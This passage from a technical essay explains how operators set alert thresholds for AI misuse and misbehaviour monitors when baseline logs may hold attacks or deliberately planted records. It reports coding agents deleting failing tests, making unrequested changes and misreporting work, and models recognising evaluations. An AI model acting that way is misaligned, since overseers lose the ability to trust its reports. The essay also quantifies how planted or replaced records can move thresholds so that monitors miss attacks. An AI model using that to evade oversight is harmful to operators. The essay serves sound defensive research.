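Step 4 follows from the mixture equation. If a benign distribution scaled by 1 − ε never rises above the observed histogram, attacks could account for the gap between the two, and the operator has no grounds for ruling that out. *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data* (Horowitz and Manski, 1992) shows that with no limit on ε, the observed data place no restriction on the clean distribution, because every record could be an error. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026), on detecting whether a language model has already seen its test questions, adds that without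 constraints on the clean reference, any observed distribution could count as clean. Nobody can show from the scores alone whether a log is contaminated.

### Chemistry teachers and attackers

Suppose two chat services each have a log of a million conversations, which a monitor has scored for weapons questions. In both logs, 998,000 ordinary conversations score below 0.80 and 2,000 score above 0.90, and the two histograms of scores are identical. The high-scoring conversations on the first service come from chemistry teachers preparing lessons about toxic gases, while those on the second come from attackers. Both operators want to flag 0.1% of benign conversations.

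| | Service with teachers | Service with attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Benign conversations | 1,000,000 | 998,000 |
| Correct threshold | 1,000th-highest score, above 0.90 | 2,998th-highest score, below 0.80 |
| Result with the higher threshold | Flags 0.1% of benign traffic | Misses half of the attacks |
| Result with the lower threshold | Flags 0.3% of benign traffic, including every teacher | Catches every attack and flags 0.1% of benign traffic |

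A program that calculates thresholds from scores receives the same input from both services, so it must set the same threshold for both, which is wrong for at least one of them. More conversations would only make the same histogram more precise. Wang saw this in a simulation of a trimmed baseline, where the target was to have 90% of clean records within the threshold. Increasing the number of calibration records from 320 to 10,000 raised the provable minimum share from 71% to 85%, but did not remove the difference between the trimmed scores and clean ones. Wang calls the problem an information limit. A numerical guarantee requires independent bounds on the contamination or a separate clean sample.

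### An upper bound on the attack share

Step 2 can be challenged because an operator may know that ε is at most some value λ. Horowitz and Manski prove the tightest possible limits on any percentile of the clean data in that case. For an alert threshold, the limits come from two extreme cases in which attacks make up a fraction λ of the log. If the attacks all score very low, the correct threshold is the score exceeded by a fraction α(1 − λ) of the log. If they all score very high, that fraction is λ + α(1 − λ). The table applies this to a million conversations with α = 0.1%.

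| Upper bound on the attack share (λ) | Highest possible threshold | Lowest possible threshold | False-positive rate at the lowest threshold if there are no attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1,000th-highest score | 1,100th | 0.11% |
| 0.05% | 1,000th | 1,500th | 0.15% |
| 0.2% | 998th | 2,998th | 0.3% |
| 1% | 990th | 10,990th | 1.1% |
| 5% | 950th | 50,950th | 5.1% |

The lowest threshold suits an operator who is mainly worried about missed attacks, because it is never above the correct one. It can raise the false-positive rate to almost α + λ, so the bound is useful only if λ is not much larger than α. With λ = 0.05%, there could be 1.5 times as many false alarms, which many operators could accept, but with λ = 5% there could be about 50 times as many.

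These limits assume that attacks are extra records mixed in with benign ones. Prompt injection instead hijacks runs that would otherwise have been benign, and the hijacked runs may be unusual ones, such as those that read a lot of email. If the operator wants the threshold that the traffic would have given without hijacking, Horowitz and Manski's wider limits for "corrupted" data apply. The threshold then lies between the score exceeded by a fraction α + λ of the log and the score exceeded by a fraction α − λ. Once λ reaches α, the data no longer give an upper limit on the threshold.

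Horowitz and Manski argue that all of robust statistics relies on an unstated bound like λ, because a breakdown point is useful only if you know whether the error rate is above or below it. They quote a textbook estimate that routine data usually contain 1% to 10% gross errors. An operator who used the 10% figure as λ would get a lowest threshold that flags a tenth of the log.

An operator could get a better bound by having reviewers read a random sample of conversations. If they read 5,990 and find no attacks, the operator can be 95% confident that ε is below 0.05%, provided the reviewers would have recognised any attack they read.

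A collection of known attacks can also give an upper bound on the share of attacks in the log. Suppose 60% of the known attacks score above 0.90, but only 0.3% of the log does. Attacks can then make up at most 0.3/0.6 = 0.5% of the log, because a larger share would put more than 0.3% of records above 0.90. *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues, 2023) describes the general version, which takes the smallest such ratio over every range of scores. The result is the largest share that fits the data, and the true share can be anything below that.

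This second method fails if the attacks in the log score lower than the known ones, which is likely when the monitor caught most of the known ones. If only 20% of all attacks score above 0.90, the correct bound is 1.5%, three times as high.

### Published figures on misuse and misbehaviour

Pramod and colleagues treat misuse as rare in deployment but give no rate. Jailbreak prompts made up nearly 0.4% of WildChat's user turns, which is one indication of the rate, though a free research service may attract more jailbreaks than a paid product.

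Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) confirms that serious attacks get into ordinary traffic. It describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, criminals used a stolen API key, the credential that gives a customer's software access to an AI model, for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A baseline drawn from that key's traffic during those weeks would have contained the attacks. The company says it chose the most notable cases and that they are not typical misuse, so they can't be used to estimate how often attacks occur.

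For coding agents, the measured rates are much higher. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan et al., 2026) used language-model classifiers to look for misbehaviour in about 43,000 sessions from five weeks of use at Meta, and found it in 29.2%. Most of this was more annoying than dangerous. The agent ignored instructions in 16% of sessions and kept failing to use a tool correctly in 14%. Unrequested changes, the category closest to a safety problem, appeared in 6.6%.

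At that rate, a monitor for unrequested changes that could flag only 2% of sessions would catch at most 30% of them, by the earlier limit of α/ε. The 6.6% is uncertain because the team required at least 80% precision from its classifiers, so up to a fifth of the detections could be wrong, and any changes the classifiers missed would add to the total. But an operator of a coding agent can't assume that ε is tiny without first deciding what counts as misbehaviour.

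### Scores that no attack would get

Suppose instead that the operator knows that no attack scores below some value, such as 0.80. On each of the two chat services, 99.8% of conversations score below 0.80, so attacks make up at most 0.2% of either log. The previous table then puts the threshold between the 998th- and 2,998th-highest scores. The first is almost exactly the correct threshold if the 2,000 high scorers are teachers, and the second if they are attackers. The operator has learned that the correct threshold depends on who the high scorers are, but still doesn't know which group they belong to.

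The assumption that some range of scores contains only benign traffic is also hard to defend. Pramod and colleagues' content-based monitors ranked prompt injections almost at random, which means many injections would fall below any cutoff. Such a range is more useful alongside a clean sample, which shows how much benign traffic to expect in it.

### A known shape

Step 3 fails if the operator knows enough about the shapes of the benign and attack score distributions. *Parameter recovery in two-component contamination mixtures* (2016) proves that if the benign distribution is known exactly and attack scores follow the same distribution shifted by an unknown amount, only one combination of attack share and shift fits the log.

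The log can determine the attack share even when benign and attack scores cover the same range. *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (2013) gives the example of two normal distributions with different means. If the operator knows the benign distribution, and it is at least as spread out as the attack distribution, the log determines the attack share. If the attack scores are more spread out, the operator could relabel some attacks as benign without changing the overall distribution of scores. When benign scores follow N(0,1) and attack scores have mean 4 and standard deviation 2, this is possible for only about 3.5% of the attacks.

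It is hard to know the shape of the benign score distribution far out in the tail, and a wrong guess there can raise the false-positive rate many times over. An operator who assumed that benign scores become steadily rarer as they rise would conclude that the 2,000 high scorers on both services were attackers. The operator would be right about one service but would wrongly flag every chemistry teacher on the other.

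### Human labels

Labels challenge step 1, and they are the most practical of these remedies because the text of a conversation contains information that its score does not. Reading twenty of the high-scoring conversations would usually show whether the users were planning lessons or attacks. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) describes how economists have made similar use of partial checks, extending Horowitz and Manski's bounds to partly verified data.

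Reviewers do not need to read the whole log. Suppose they read the top 3,000 conversations on the service with attackers and find 2,000 attacks and 1,000 benign conversations. If the unread conversations contain no attacks, the correct threshold is the 998th-highest benign score. If 5% of them are attacks, the log has fewer benign conversations, so the correct threshold is the 948th-highest benign score. The threshold therefore depends little on how many attacks remain unread.

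The monitor would still miss those low-scoring attacks. Labeling also fails if a teacher and an attacker would write the same question, because a reviewer cannot tell from the text who sent it.

### Misbehaviour since launch

Suppose a coding agent has deleted failing tests in 3% of its tasks since launch, and the operator sets a threshold that flags 1% of its log. Even if the monitor scores those tasks above all others, it can catch only a third of them. The weekly flag rate stays close to 1%, so the operator sees nothing unusual. A steady rate is generally poor evidence that nothing is wrong. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) shows that a monitor that adjusts its own threshold can keep its alarm rate exactly on target while missing a fault that develops slowly.

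Engineers often search past data for change points, the times when a process shifted. This can find misbehaviour that began partway through a log, but not misbehaviour present throughout. Jones-Farmer and colleagues discuss a similar weakness in self-starting charts, which skip the study of past data and update their limits with each new measurement. If the process was faulty from the beginning, the early estimates can be badly wrong. One suggested remedy is to run the chart backwards as well, from the newest measurement to the oldest. That helps if the fault has since ended, but not if an agent has deleted tests throughout the log, because the chart then shows no shift in either direction.

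Comparing models can reveal some of these habits. Nanda and colleagues found that the agent failed to follow instructions in 18.7% of sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 13.2% with Claude Opus 4.5. The rates of endless loops were 2.2% and 3.6%, respectively. Each model's rates would have looked normal in its own log. Comparing the models would not have shown that tool failures were a problem, however, because the rates were almost equal, at 11.0% and 11.1%.

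Using a separate baseline for each project could make a monitor less likely to flag problems where they are most common. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions for problems such as misreading the developer's intent, overstepping the request or reporting the work inaccurately. After a session with a problem, the next session in the same repository had a 51.9% chance of one, compared with 33.6% otherwise. If problems concentrate in certain repositories and the monitor gives those sessions high scores, those repositories would get the highest thresholds.

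### Attacks that leave no trace in the scores

If attacks have exactly the same score distribution as benign traffic, the log looks the same with or without them, and no statistical test can do better than guessing. Attacks whose scores differ only slightly are nearly as hard to detect. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* measures the difference with a quantity ρ. Here, ρ² is the average of (*r* − 1)² over benign records, where *r* is how many times more likely a score is among attacks than among benign records. When the difference is small, the smallest share of attacks that anyone could reliably detect in *m* records is roughly 1/(ρ√*m*).

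If benign and attack scores are both normally distributed, and attacks score a tenth of a standard deviation higher on average, then ρ is about 0.1. With a million records, even an operator who knew the benign distribution exactly could detect attacks only if they made up at least about 1% of the records.

Attacks in the baseline do not distort the threshold if their scores are distributed like those of benign traffic. A monitor set to flag 0.1% of traffic then has the false-positive rate the operator intended, but it also catches only 0.1% of the attacks. Removing the attacks from the baseline would not help, because catching more of them at the same false-positive rate requires a score that better separates them from benign traffic.

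Past data can fail to determine a safe threshold when attackers split a harmful task into requests that look harmless separately. Pramod and colleagues' harmful tasks each consist of three to thirteen such requests, and a harder version mixes in requests that really are harmless. A monitor that scores each message separately has very little to detect. Reviewers who labelled single messages would also mark them as benign, so their labels would not reveal the attacks. Scoring and labelling whole conversations could reveal them, because the combined requests show the goal.

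### Pooling groups and periods

A baseline can also fail without containing any attacks. Suppose 900,000 conversations come from ordinary users, whose scores follow N(0,1), and 100,000 come from security researchers, whose scores follow N(2,1). The threshold that flags 0.1% of the combined log is 4.33.

| | Ordinary users | Security researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold that flags 0.1% of the group | 3.09 | 5.09 |
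| False-positive rate with the pooled threshold | 0.0007% | 1.0% |
| Benign conversations flagged | about 7 | about 990 |

The pooled threshold meets the overall target but suits neither group. It flags researchers at ten times the intended rate. If the scores of attackers with ordinary accounts follow N(4,1), the pooled threshold catches 37% of their attacks, while a threshold set on ordinary users alone catches 82%.

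Control-chart engineers try to avoid this by sampling each machine separately, before the machines' outputs mix. In Zwetsloot and colleagues' example of vibration data, engineers separate normal running from maintenance and energy-saving modes before setting limits. Alfano and colleagues likewise use separate starting thresholds for requests and assistance, since benign scores differ between the two.

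Splitting the log has its own risk, because a few attacks can make up a larger share of a small group. If 200 attackers pose as security researchers, they make up 0.02% of the million conversations but 0.2% of the researchers' log, which is twice the flag rate. A threshold set on the researchers' log alone would therefore catch at most half of the attackers. Small groups may also have too few records to set an extreme threshold.

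Choosing a baseline period raises the same problem. Jones-Farmer and colleagues call it a mistake to combine data from before and after a shift in the process, but they also advise collecting data for long enough to cover both short- and long-term variation. For a chat service, a two-week baseline might miss exam season, when users ask more chemistry questions, while a two-year baseline might span several versions of the model.

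Later traffic can differ greatly from the baseline. Gao used one group of agent tasks to set a threshold meant to flag at most 10% of harmless tasks, but it flagged 14 of 75 harmless test tasks (18.67%). If both sets had come from the same distribution, the chance of at least 14 flags would have been about 0.17%, so Gao concluded that the two sets differed.

### A stable process and an acceptable one

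Process engineers distinguish control limits, which describe what a process normally does, from specification limits, which the designer or customer sets to define what the product must be.

Suppose a customer needs rods between 9.9 and 10.1 millimetres long, and a machine cuts them with an average length of 10.3 and a standard deviation of 0.02. The process is stable within its control limits of 10.24 and 10.36, but every rod is too long. Engineers therefore separately assess a stable process's *capability*, its ability to meet the specification. Conversely, Zwetsloot and colleagues note that in a highly capable process, a real shift may be too small to matter, and they support wider control limits in that case.

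A percentile threshold for an AI monitor is a control limit, because it separates unusual records from typical ones. A specification corresponds to a written policy, such as a rule that the agent must not copy passwords unless a user asks it to. Pramod and colleagues define a monitor's task using this kind of safety specification, but warn that it is always incomplete because nobody can list every harmful aim in advance.

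An operator can check whether an agent complies with the policy by having reviewers read a random sample of its tasks. If the policy allows improper copying in one task in 10,000 and reviewers find it in 5 of 1,000 random tasks, the agent violates the policy, even if its scores have been stable.

Shewhart wrote in 1939 that choosing the sample is the hardest job, and that if an engineer chooses it without regard to the assignable causes present, the resulting limits are almost bound to be "subject to a huge error". Jones-Farmer and colleagues describe why this is so hard to avoid. Engineers need a model of the process to judge whether it is stable, but they can't choose a model until it is stable, and the paper offers "no clear roadmap" out of this circle. An AI operator who uses percentiles doesn't have to choose a distribution, but still has to choose the sample.

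### When a retrospective baseline fails

| Condition | What the scores and alerts show | What else could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks may exceed the flag rate, and nobody has bounded their share | Flag rate on target | Nearly every alert is a real attack, as are many records just below the threshold |
| A high-scoring group could be benign or hostile | A separate cluster at the top of the histogram | Reading a few of its conversations, if their purpose is clear |
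| Reviewers cannot tell attacks from legitimate use | High scores with no clear explanation | Many undecided cases and frequent disagreement between reviewers |
| The model has misbehaved since launch | Steady flag rate and no change point | Policy violations in a random sample, or different behaviour from another model on the same tasks |
| Attacks score like benign traffic | Nothing unusual | Reports from victims, stolen credentials, or a monitor that scores whole conversations |
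| The baseline combines different groups or periods | Flag rate on target overall but far from it within groups or weeks | Alerts that come mostly from one kind of user |
| New traffic differs from the baseline | Flag rate moves away from its target | A new model version, new customers or seasonal use |

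## Baselines poisoned on purpose

A contaminated baseline is poisoned only if someone planted the contaminating records to influence the threshold. Suppose three companies each have a baseline of a million conversations, contaminated by 500 records that should not be there. At the first, engineers forgot to remove their own security tests. At the second, 500 users tried jailbreaks that month without thinking about how the company sets its threshold. At the third, someone planted the records to raise the next threshold, so only that baseline is poisoned.

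Planted records can do more harm because someone chose their scores. They also don't have to be attacks, because any harmless conversation with a high score takes up a place above the threshold. A reviewer would correctly label such a conversation benign, so Label-Trim would not remove it.

*Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of poisoning attack. Integrity attacks make a detector miss a real attack, and availability attacks make it raise many false alarms. For a percentile threshold, an integrity attack raises the threshold and an availability attack lowers it.

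### Adding records and replacing them

An outsider with an ordinary account can only add records to a log. An intruder with write access, or an agent that can edit its own log, could also delete or overwrite benign records.

If someone only adds records, every benign record stays in the baseline. The earlier limit of α/(1 − ε) on the false-positive rate then holds whatever the planted records score. Several other results rest on assumptions that a poisoner can break:

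- Bashari and colleagues' lemma makes a contaminated test conservative only if the bad records in the baseline tend to score high. Planted records can score low.
- Carpentier and colleagues' estimate from the lowest scores assumes that contamination only raises scores.
- The limit of α/ε on the catch rate covers later attacks that score like the bad records in the baseline. If the planted records score higher than the attacks that follow, the catch rate can be far below that limit.

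Replacing records is worse, because an attacker can choose which benign records to remove based on their scores. The remaining benign records are no longer a fair sample of benign traffic, and even the limit of α/(1 − ε) no longer holds. An operator can cause a mild version of this problem without any attacker by leaving flagged records out of the next baseline.

*LLmFPCA-detect* (Dubey, Guha and colleagues, 2025) compares contamination that is independent of the scores with contamination that depends on them. The method is meant to find people whose writing has become unusual. A language model rates the emotions in each person's texts, and the person's most unusual period is ranked against those of a reference group. The paper's current version, from December 2026, gives a correction for each kind of contamination. Let *n* be the number of references, *C* the number of references that score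 at least as high as the new person, and *b* the largest number of references that could be contaminated.

If the bad references got in regardless of anyone's score, the corrected p-value is

*p* = (1 + *C*) / (*n* − *b* + 1)

If someone may have replaced references because of their scores, it is

*p* = (1 + *b* + *C*) / (*n* + 1)

The first formula counts only the references that must be clean. The second assumes that all *b* replaced references would have outscored the new person.

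Suppose a baseline has 1,000 benign records and α = 1%. An intruder replaces the five highest-scoring records with very low-scoring ones, and the operator knows that *b* is at most 5.

| Rule | Baseline records that may score at least as high as a flagged one | False-positive rate after the replacement | False-positive rate if nobody replaced anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 9 | 1.5% | 1.0% |
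| Correction for score-independent contamination | 8 | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| Correction for replaced records | 4 | 1.0% | 0.5% |

Without a correction, the monitor flags a new benign record if at most nine of the remaining records score at least as high. Because five high-scoring records are missing, this happens when at most 14 of the original records score that high, which has a probability of 15 in 1,001. The first correction barely helps. The second restores the 1% rate, but if nobody tampered with the baseline, the monitor produces only half the allowed false alarms and misses attacks it could have caught.

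Dubey and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. The uncorrected test became conservative and lost power when high-scoring outliers entered the reference group at random, as Bashari and colleagues' lemma predicts. Low-scoring outliers entering at random pushed false alarms above the target, and the first correction fixed this. When the simulation replaced the highest clean references, false alarms rose well above the target and only the second correction worked.

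That protection greatly reduced the test's ability to flag anyone, because the reference groups were small. The smallest possible p-value under the second correction is (*b* + 1)/(*n* + 1), or about 12% with 40 references and *b* = 4. At a 5% target, replacing 5% or more of the references left few or no groups in which the corrected test could flag anyone. With a log of a million conversations and α = 0.1%, the corrected test can still flag records as long as *b* is below 1,000.

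### How far *k* replaced records can move a threshold

The damage to a percentile threshold has an exact limit. Suppose a clean baseline has *n* records with no tied scores, and *s*(*j*) is the *j*-th highest score. The operator sets the threshold at *s*(*r*), where *r* = α*n*. Someone then replaces *k* records with others that can have any scores, and the operator recalculates the threshold.

The threshold rises most if the new records all score very high. Only *r* − *k* − 1 of the original records score above *s*(*r* − *k*). If all *k* new records also score above it, that makes *r* − 1 records, so the new *r*-th highest score is at most *s*(*r* − *k*).

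The threshold falls most if the replaced records came from the top. Of the *r* + *k* highest original records, at least *r* must survive. The new *r*-th highest score therefore cannot be below *s*(*r* + *k*). Together,

*s*(*r* + *k*) ≤ new threshold ≤ *s*(*r* − *k*)

Once *k* reaches *r*, the new records can fill every place above the threshold, and the upper limit disappears. Apart from sampling error, the false-positive rate stays between α − *k*/*n* and α + *k*/*n*. This agrees with Horowitz and Manski's limits for corrupted data.

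The next table applies the formula to a million records with α = 0.1%. The last column uses the running example, in which a clean baseline gives a catch rate of 82%.

| Records replaced | Possible thresholds, as ranks in the clean baseline | False-positive rate | Lowest possible catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 900th to 1,100th | 0.09% to 0.11% | 81% |
| 500 | 500th to 1,500th | 0.05% to 0.15% | 76% |
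| 900 | 100th to 1,900th | 0.01% to 0.19% | 61% |
| 990 | 10th to 1,990th | 0.001% to 0.199% | 40% |
| 1,000 | No upper limit, down to 2,000th | 0% to 0.2% | 0% |

The catch rate falls slowly until the planted records have nearly used up the flag budget, and then drops sharply. Before that point, a poisoner gains very little by choosing the records' scores. In the earlier example, 500 ordinary attacks in the baseline cut the catch rate to 78%, and 500 planted records can cut it only to 76%. With 2,000 records, ordinary attacks cut the catch rate to 49%, while planted ones can cut it to zero.

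Keeping the log secret, so that a poisoner cannot see the other scores, may add little protection. In *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, Blanc and Valiant (2024) conclude that private data do not give much more robustness than public data. They prove that any method that withstands attackers who corrupt a sample without seeing it can be made to withstand attackers who see it first. The operator does this by collecting a larger sample and running the method on a random part of it.

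The theorem has limited practical use here. The sample size it guarantees to be sufficient grows with the fourth power of the original, so a method that needs 1,000 records could require a trillion or more. An attacker who can't see the sample may still know the distribution it came from, and so be more dangerous than random contamination. Random subsampling also leaves the share of planted records about the same. If that share is 0.2% of the log, it will still be about twice a flag rate of 0.1% in the subsample.

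### Poisoned detectors on a computer network

The best-known early experiments were on detectors that learn what normal network traffic looks like. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) used data from Abilene, a backbone network with 12 sites. The data recorded the traffic on 54 links every five minutes, or 2,016 times a week.

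The detector used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the main patterns in which many measurements rise and fall together. It fitted four patterns to one week of traffic and raised an alert when the next week's traffic departed too far from them. The simulated attacker controlled one site and planned a denial-of-service attack, which floods a target with traffic. During the first week, the attacker sent junk traffic along the route the attack would take, so that the fitted patterns would include large swings there.

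| Poisoning before the attack | Attacks missed |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| One week, 4% more traffic on the affected links | About 8% |
| One week, 10% more traffic | 24% |
| Three weeks, with traffic rising by 5% a week | 50% |

The gradual version works because each week's poisoned traffic helps define what counts as normal the next week. The companion paper *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* reports that gradual poisoning needs much less junk traffic and only moderately more time. Fitting more patterns did not protect the detector.

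Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) then tested three poisoning schemes and developed a defence in *Antidote*. *Integrity Attack Case Study*, a later book chapter by four members of the team (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019), reports that this defence, which replaces PCA with a more robust way of fitting the patterns, made the detector resilient to poisoning. The detector also had a significantly lower false-positive rate than one using ordinary PCA when both were poisoned.

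A robust fit also needs a robust threshold. If the fit ignores the junk traffic, that traffic shows up as large departures from the normal patterns. Those departures would raise a threshold based on their mean and standard deviation, and the resulting masking would remove some of the robust fit's benefit.

### Detectors in physical plants

Kravchik and Shabtai found that detectors in industrial plants were much harder to poison. They studied an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct normal sensor readings. It raises an alert when its reconstruction is poor. Their data came from SWaT, a small-scale water treatment plant built for security research. The simulated attacker controlled a sensor, knew everything about the detector, and could feed it false readings over many rounds of retraining. However, the operator retrained only on readings that had not raised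 an alert, so the false readings had to avoid raising one.

None of the ten attacks tested could be hidden at full strength, but four went undetected once weakened. One of these was so weak that the detector missed it even without poisoning, and lowering the alert threshold from 0.2 to 0.1 exposed it. For the other three, adding two related sensors to the model prevented the poisoning. On artificial signals, the largest attack that poisoning could hide required more poisoned samples than there were training samples.

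Kravchik and Shabtai suggest that the laws of physics help the defender. If an attacker reports a false water level, that level has to stay consistent with the flow into the tank.

*Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) later partly reversed this finding. Its attacks on a simulated chemical plant succeeded in all four scenarios, using 4 to 11 poisoned sequences in each. The poisoned detector raised no alerts in three scenarios, and in the fourth it raised them only just before the plant shut down, too late to help. The attacker needed a lot of preparation, including separate models to predict how the plant would react to the false readings and when it would shut down.

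Kravchik and colleagues still describe the detectors as inherently somewhat robust, because most attacks in the study required long poisoned sequences. Poisoning was harder when thresholds were lower, when detectors used longer stretches of data, and when two different detectors ran in parallel. On one artificial signal, the attacker needed 8 poisoned samples to defeat one detector and 5 to defeat the other, but 62 to defeat both at once.

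#### A 2026 comparison of eleven detectors

In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) compared eleven detectors on the SWaT data. They added attack records to the normal training data, in amounts from 1% to 10% of its original size. In one version they picked the attacks at random, and in another they picked those closest to the average normal record. In a third, they added noise to normal records, which had little effect.

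They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the catch rate with the share of alerts that are real attacks. A perfect detector scores 1.

| Detector | How it scores a record | F1 with clean training data | Largest loss from contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Error in reconstructing a sequence | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor | Density of similar records nearby | 0.876 | 0.660 |
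| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-closest record | 0.848 | 0.648 |
| PCA | Distance from the main patterns | 0.813 | 0.045 |
| Isolation forest | Ease of separating it from the rest | 0.733 | 0.000 |
| Minimum covariance determinant | Robust distance from the centre | 0.726 | 0.126 |

The detectors that did best on clean data were often the most fragile. With random attacks equal to 1% of the training data, the nearest-neighbour detector's score fell from 0.848 to about 0.335. This kind of detector is vulnerable because a few stored attacks are enough to give a later attack close neighbours.

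Contamination in the 2026 study barely reduced PCA's performance, although Rubinstein and colleagues had raised PCA's miss rate from 4% to 50% with junk traffic on Abilene. They designed that traffic to defeat PCA, whereas the 2026 study's contamination did not target any particular detector. Good results against random contamination are therefore weak evidence that a detector can withstand deliberate poisoning. Choosing a method described as robust does not guarantee safety either, since the minimum covariance determinant lost more performance than ordinary PCA. However, that comparison covers one dataset, and the study tuned PCA but left the other method at its default settings.

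After each round of contamination, Ozbek and colleagues chose a new threshold using the same clean, labelled records. The losses in the table therefore come from damaged scores, not from a misplaced threshold. An operator who fits a detector and sets its threshold using the same contaminated log could have both problems.

#### What carries over to AI monitors

These experiments used network traffic, plant sensors and simulated data, and none measured a deployed AI monitor. They don't show how often anyone poisons an AI service's baseline or how well the poisoning works.

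The results on damaged scores apply most directly to monitors that compare new traffic with past traffic, such as Liu and colleagues' model-extraction detector. Probes and text monitors with fixed weights avoid that damage, but the limit for *k* replaced records applies to any monitor with a percentile threshold. A chat service has no close equivalent to the physical constraints that protected the water plant, because users can write whatever they like.

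### Defences

#### Limits on each account's share

A correction for *b* bad records is useful only if the operator has some reason to trust the value of *b*. Dubey and colleagues warn that this value has to come from outside the data, and that the contamination rate for the whole population does not tell the operator how many bad records are in a particular reference group.

One way to get such a number is to limit how many records any account can contribute. Suppose the operator draws at most five random conversations from each account and believes that no poisoner controls more than 20 accounts. The operator can then assume that at most 100 of the million baseline records are planted. Without the limit, a single busy account could supply 1,000 records and use up the flag budget. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* similarly derives bounds on poisoning from limits on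 the attacker, for detectors that measure distance from the average of past data.

The estimate of 20 accounts is the weak point, because accounts may be easy to open or steal. An operator could apply the limit to each verified customer or payment method instead. The limit also changes what the baseline represents. If one company's software produces 300,000 of the million conversations, a limit of five removes nearly all of them, and the threshold may not suit that company's traffic, which may need its own.

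Account limits do nothing about an agent that misbehaves by habit, since the same model produced the records in every account.

#### A correction for planted or replaced records

Given *b*, the operator must decide which error to guard against. *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (2024) makes a similar distinction for classifiers that output a set of possible answers. A poisoner may try to add answers to the set or remove them, and protection against one does not imply protection against the other.

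Dubey and colleagues' second formula raises the threshold to guard against false alarms, which is the wrong direction for an operator who fears that someone has already pushed it up. An operator worried about missed attacks can use the lowest possible threshold, as with an upper bound on the attack share. Here that is the (*r* + *b*)-th highest score in the log instead of the *r*-th.

With α = 0.1% and *b* = 100, the threshold moves from the 1,000th-highest score to the 1,100th. The false-positive rate is then between 0.1% and 0.12%. It reaches 0.12% if the intruder was trying to lower the threshold, because the correction lowers it further. With *b* = 1,000, the upper figure would be 0.3%.

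*Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) uses the same idea when an attacker can alter the calibration records. It considers every clean dataset that the attacker could have altered to produce the observed one, and uses the most cautious threshold that any of them gives.

#### Robust fitting

Limits based on the median and the MAD resist small numbers of planted records as well as they resist accidental outliers. If someone replaces 1,000 of a million records whose scores follow N(0,1), the median moves by less than 0.003.

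Here too, replacing benign records does more harm than adding planted ones. When planted records make up 5% of the baseline, adding them moves that median by at most 0.066, but replacing benign records with them can move it by 0.126. These limits still depend on the assumed shape of the benign score distribution.

#### Provenance checks

A provenance check shows where a record came from and whether anyone has changed it since. Ozbek and colleagues list several ways bad records can get into training data, including missing labels, careless merging of files and tampering with stored measurements. They conclude that operators need integrity controls for such data, though they did not test any.

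An operator could write each record to a log that nobody can edit, and compare the baseline with that log before calculating a threshold. This would prevent a poisoner from deleting or replacing benign records, so correcting for poisoning would add fewer false positives. If a poisoner can only add records, up to 100 of them, a threshold at the 1,100th-highest score has a false-positive rate between 0.1% and 0.11%, instead of up to 0.12%. The log would not stop anyone from planting records through an ordinary account, because those records are genuine.

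The flag rate on new traffic is another check. If someone planted 500 very high-scoring records and then stopped, the monitor would flag only about 500 of the next million benign conversations instead of 1,000. An unexplained drop of that size is a reason to inspect the baseline, although ordinary changes in traffic can also cause one. If the poisoner kept sending such records, the flag rate would stay on target, but reviewers would see many odd, harmless conversations in their queue.

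## Reference data known to be clean

Account limits and tamper-proof logs reduce the harm that bad records can do, but the operator still has to guess how many bad records the baseline contains. The operator can avoid that guess by setting the threshold only from a separate reference set of records they have good reason to believe are benign. Attacks in the log then cannot move the threshold. However, a reference set is usually far smaller than the log, and its records may not resemble live traffic.

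### Three sources of clean records

An operator can have people read every record in a random sample of live traffic, collect traffic from users it trusts, or stage harmless tasks and record what happens.

| Source | Why the operator believes it is clean | What could still contaminate it | How it differs from live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully reviewed sample | Someone read every record | Attacks that reviewers do not recognise | Very little, unless reviewers set aside the hard cases |
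| Trusted users | The operator knows who sent the requests | Stolen accounts, prompt injection, misbehaviour by the agent | Different tasks and habits |
| Staged tasks | The operator wrote the tasks and controls the tools | Misbehaviour by the agent | Often simpler and more uniform |

A reviewed sample is drawn from live traffic, so it resembles that traffic more closely than any other source does, but it also takes the most reviewer time. At two minutes per conversation, reviewing 3,000 conversations takes 100 hours. Label-Trim needs fewer labels because reviewers read only the top of the log and leave the rest unread.

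Trusted users might be the operator's own employees or business customers whose identity it has checked. Knowing who they are is evidence that they are not attackers, but not that their traffic is clean. A prompt injection can arrive in an employee's inbox as easily as in anyone else's, and an agent that habitually deletes failing tests will do so for employees too. Traffic from trusted users is therefore a better reference for monitors that look for misuse by users than for monitors of the agent itself. This traffic can also leave out whole groups of honest users. If the chat service with 2,000 chemistry teachers set its threshold using traffic from employees who never ask about toxic gases, the monitor would probably flag every teacher.

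Staged tasks are easy to produce in large numbers. In the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues, one language model, Gemma 4, completed every trace and simulated every tool, so no outsider could have planted anything in the benign traces. However, real users and real tools vary much more. An agent can also misbehave during a harmless staged task, so someone still has to check the results. Staged runs are a weaker reference for models that recognise tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

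### How many clean units a threshold needs

Gao sets a threshold from *m* independent benign units as follows:

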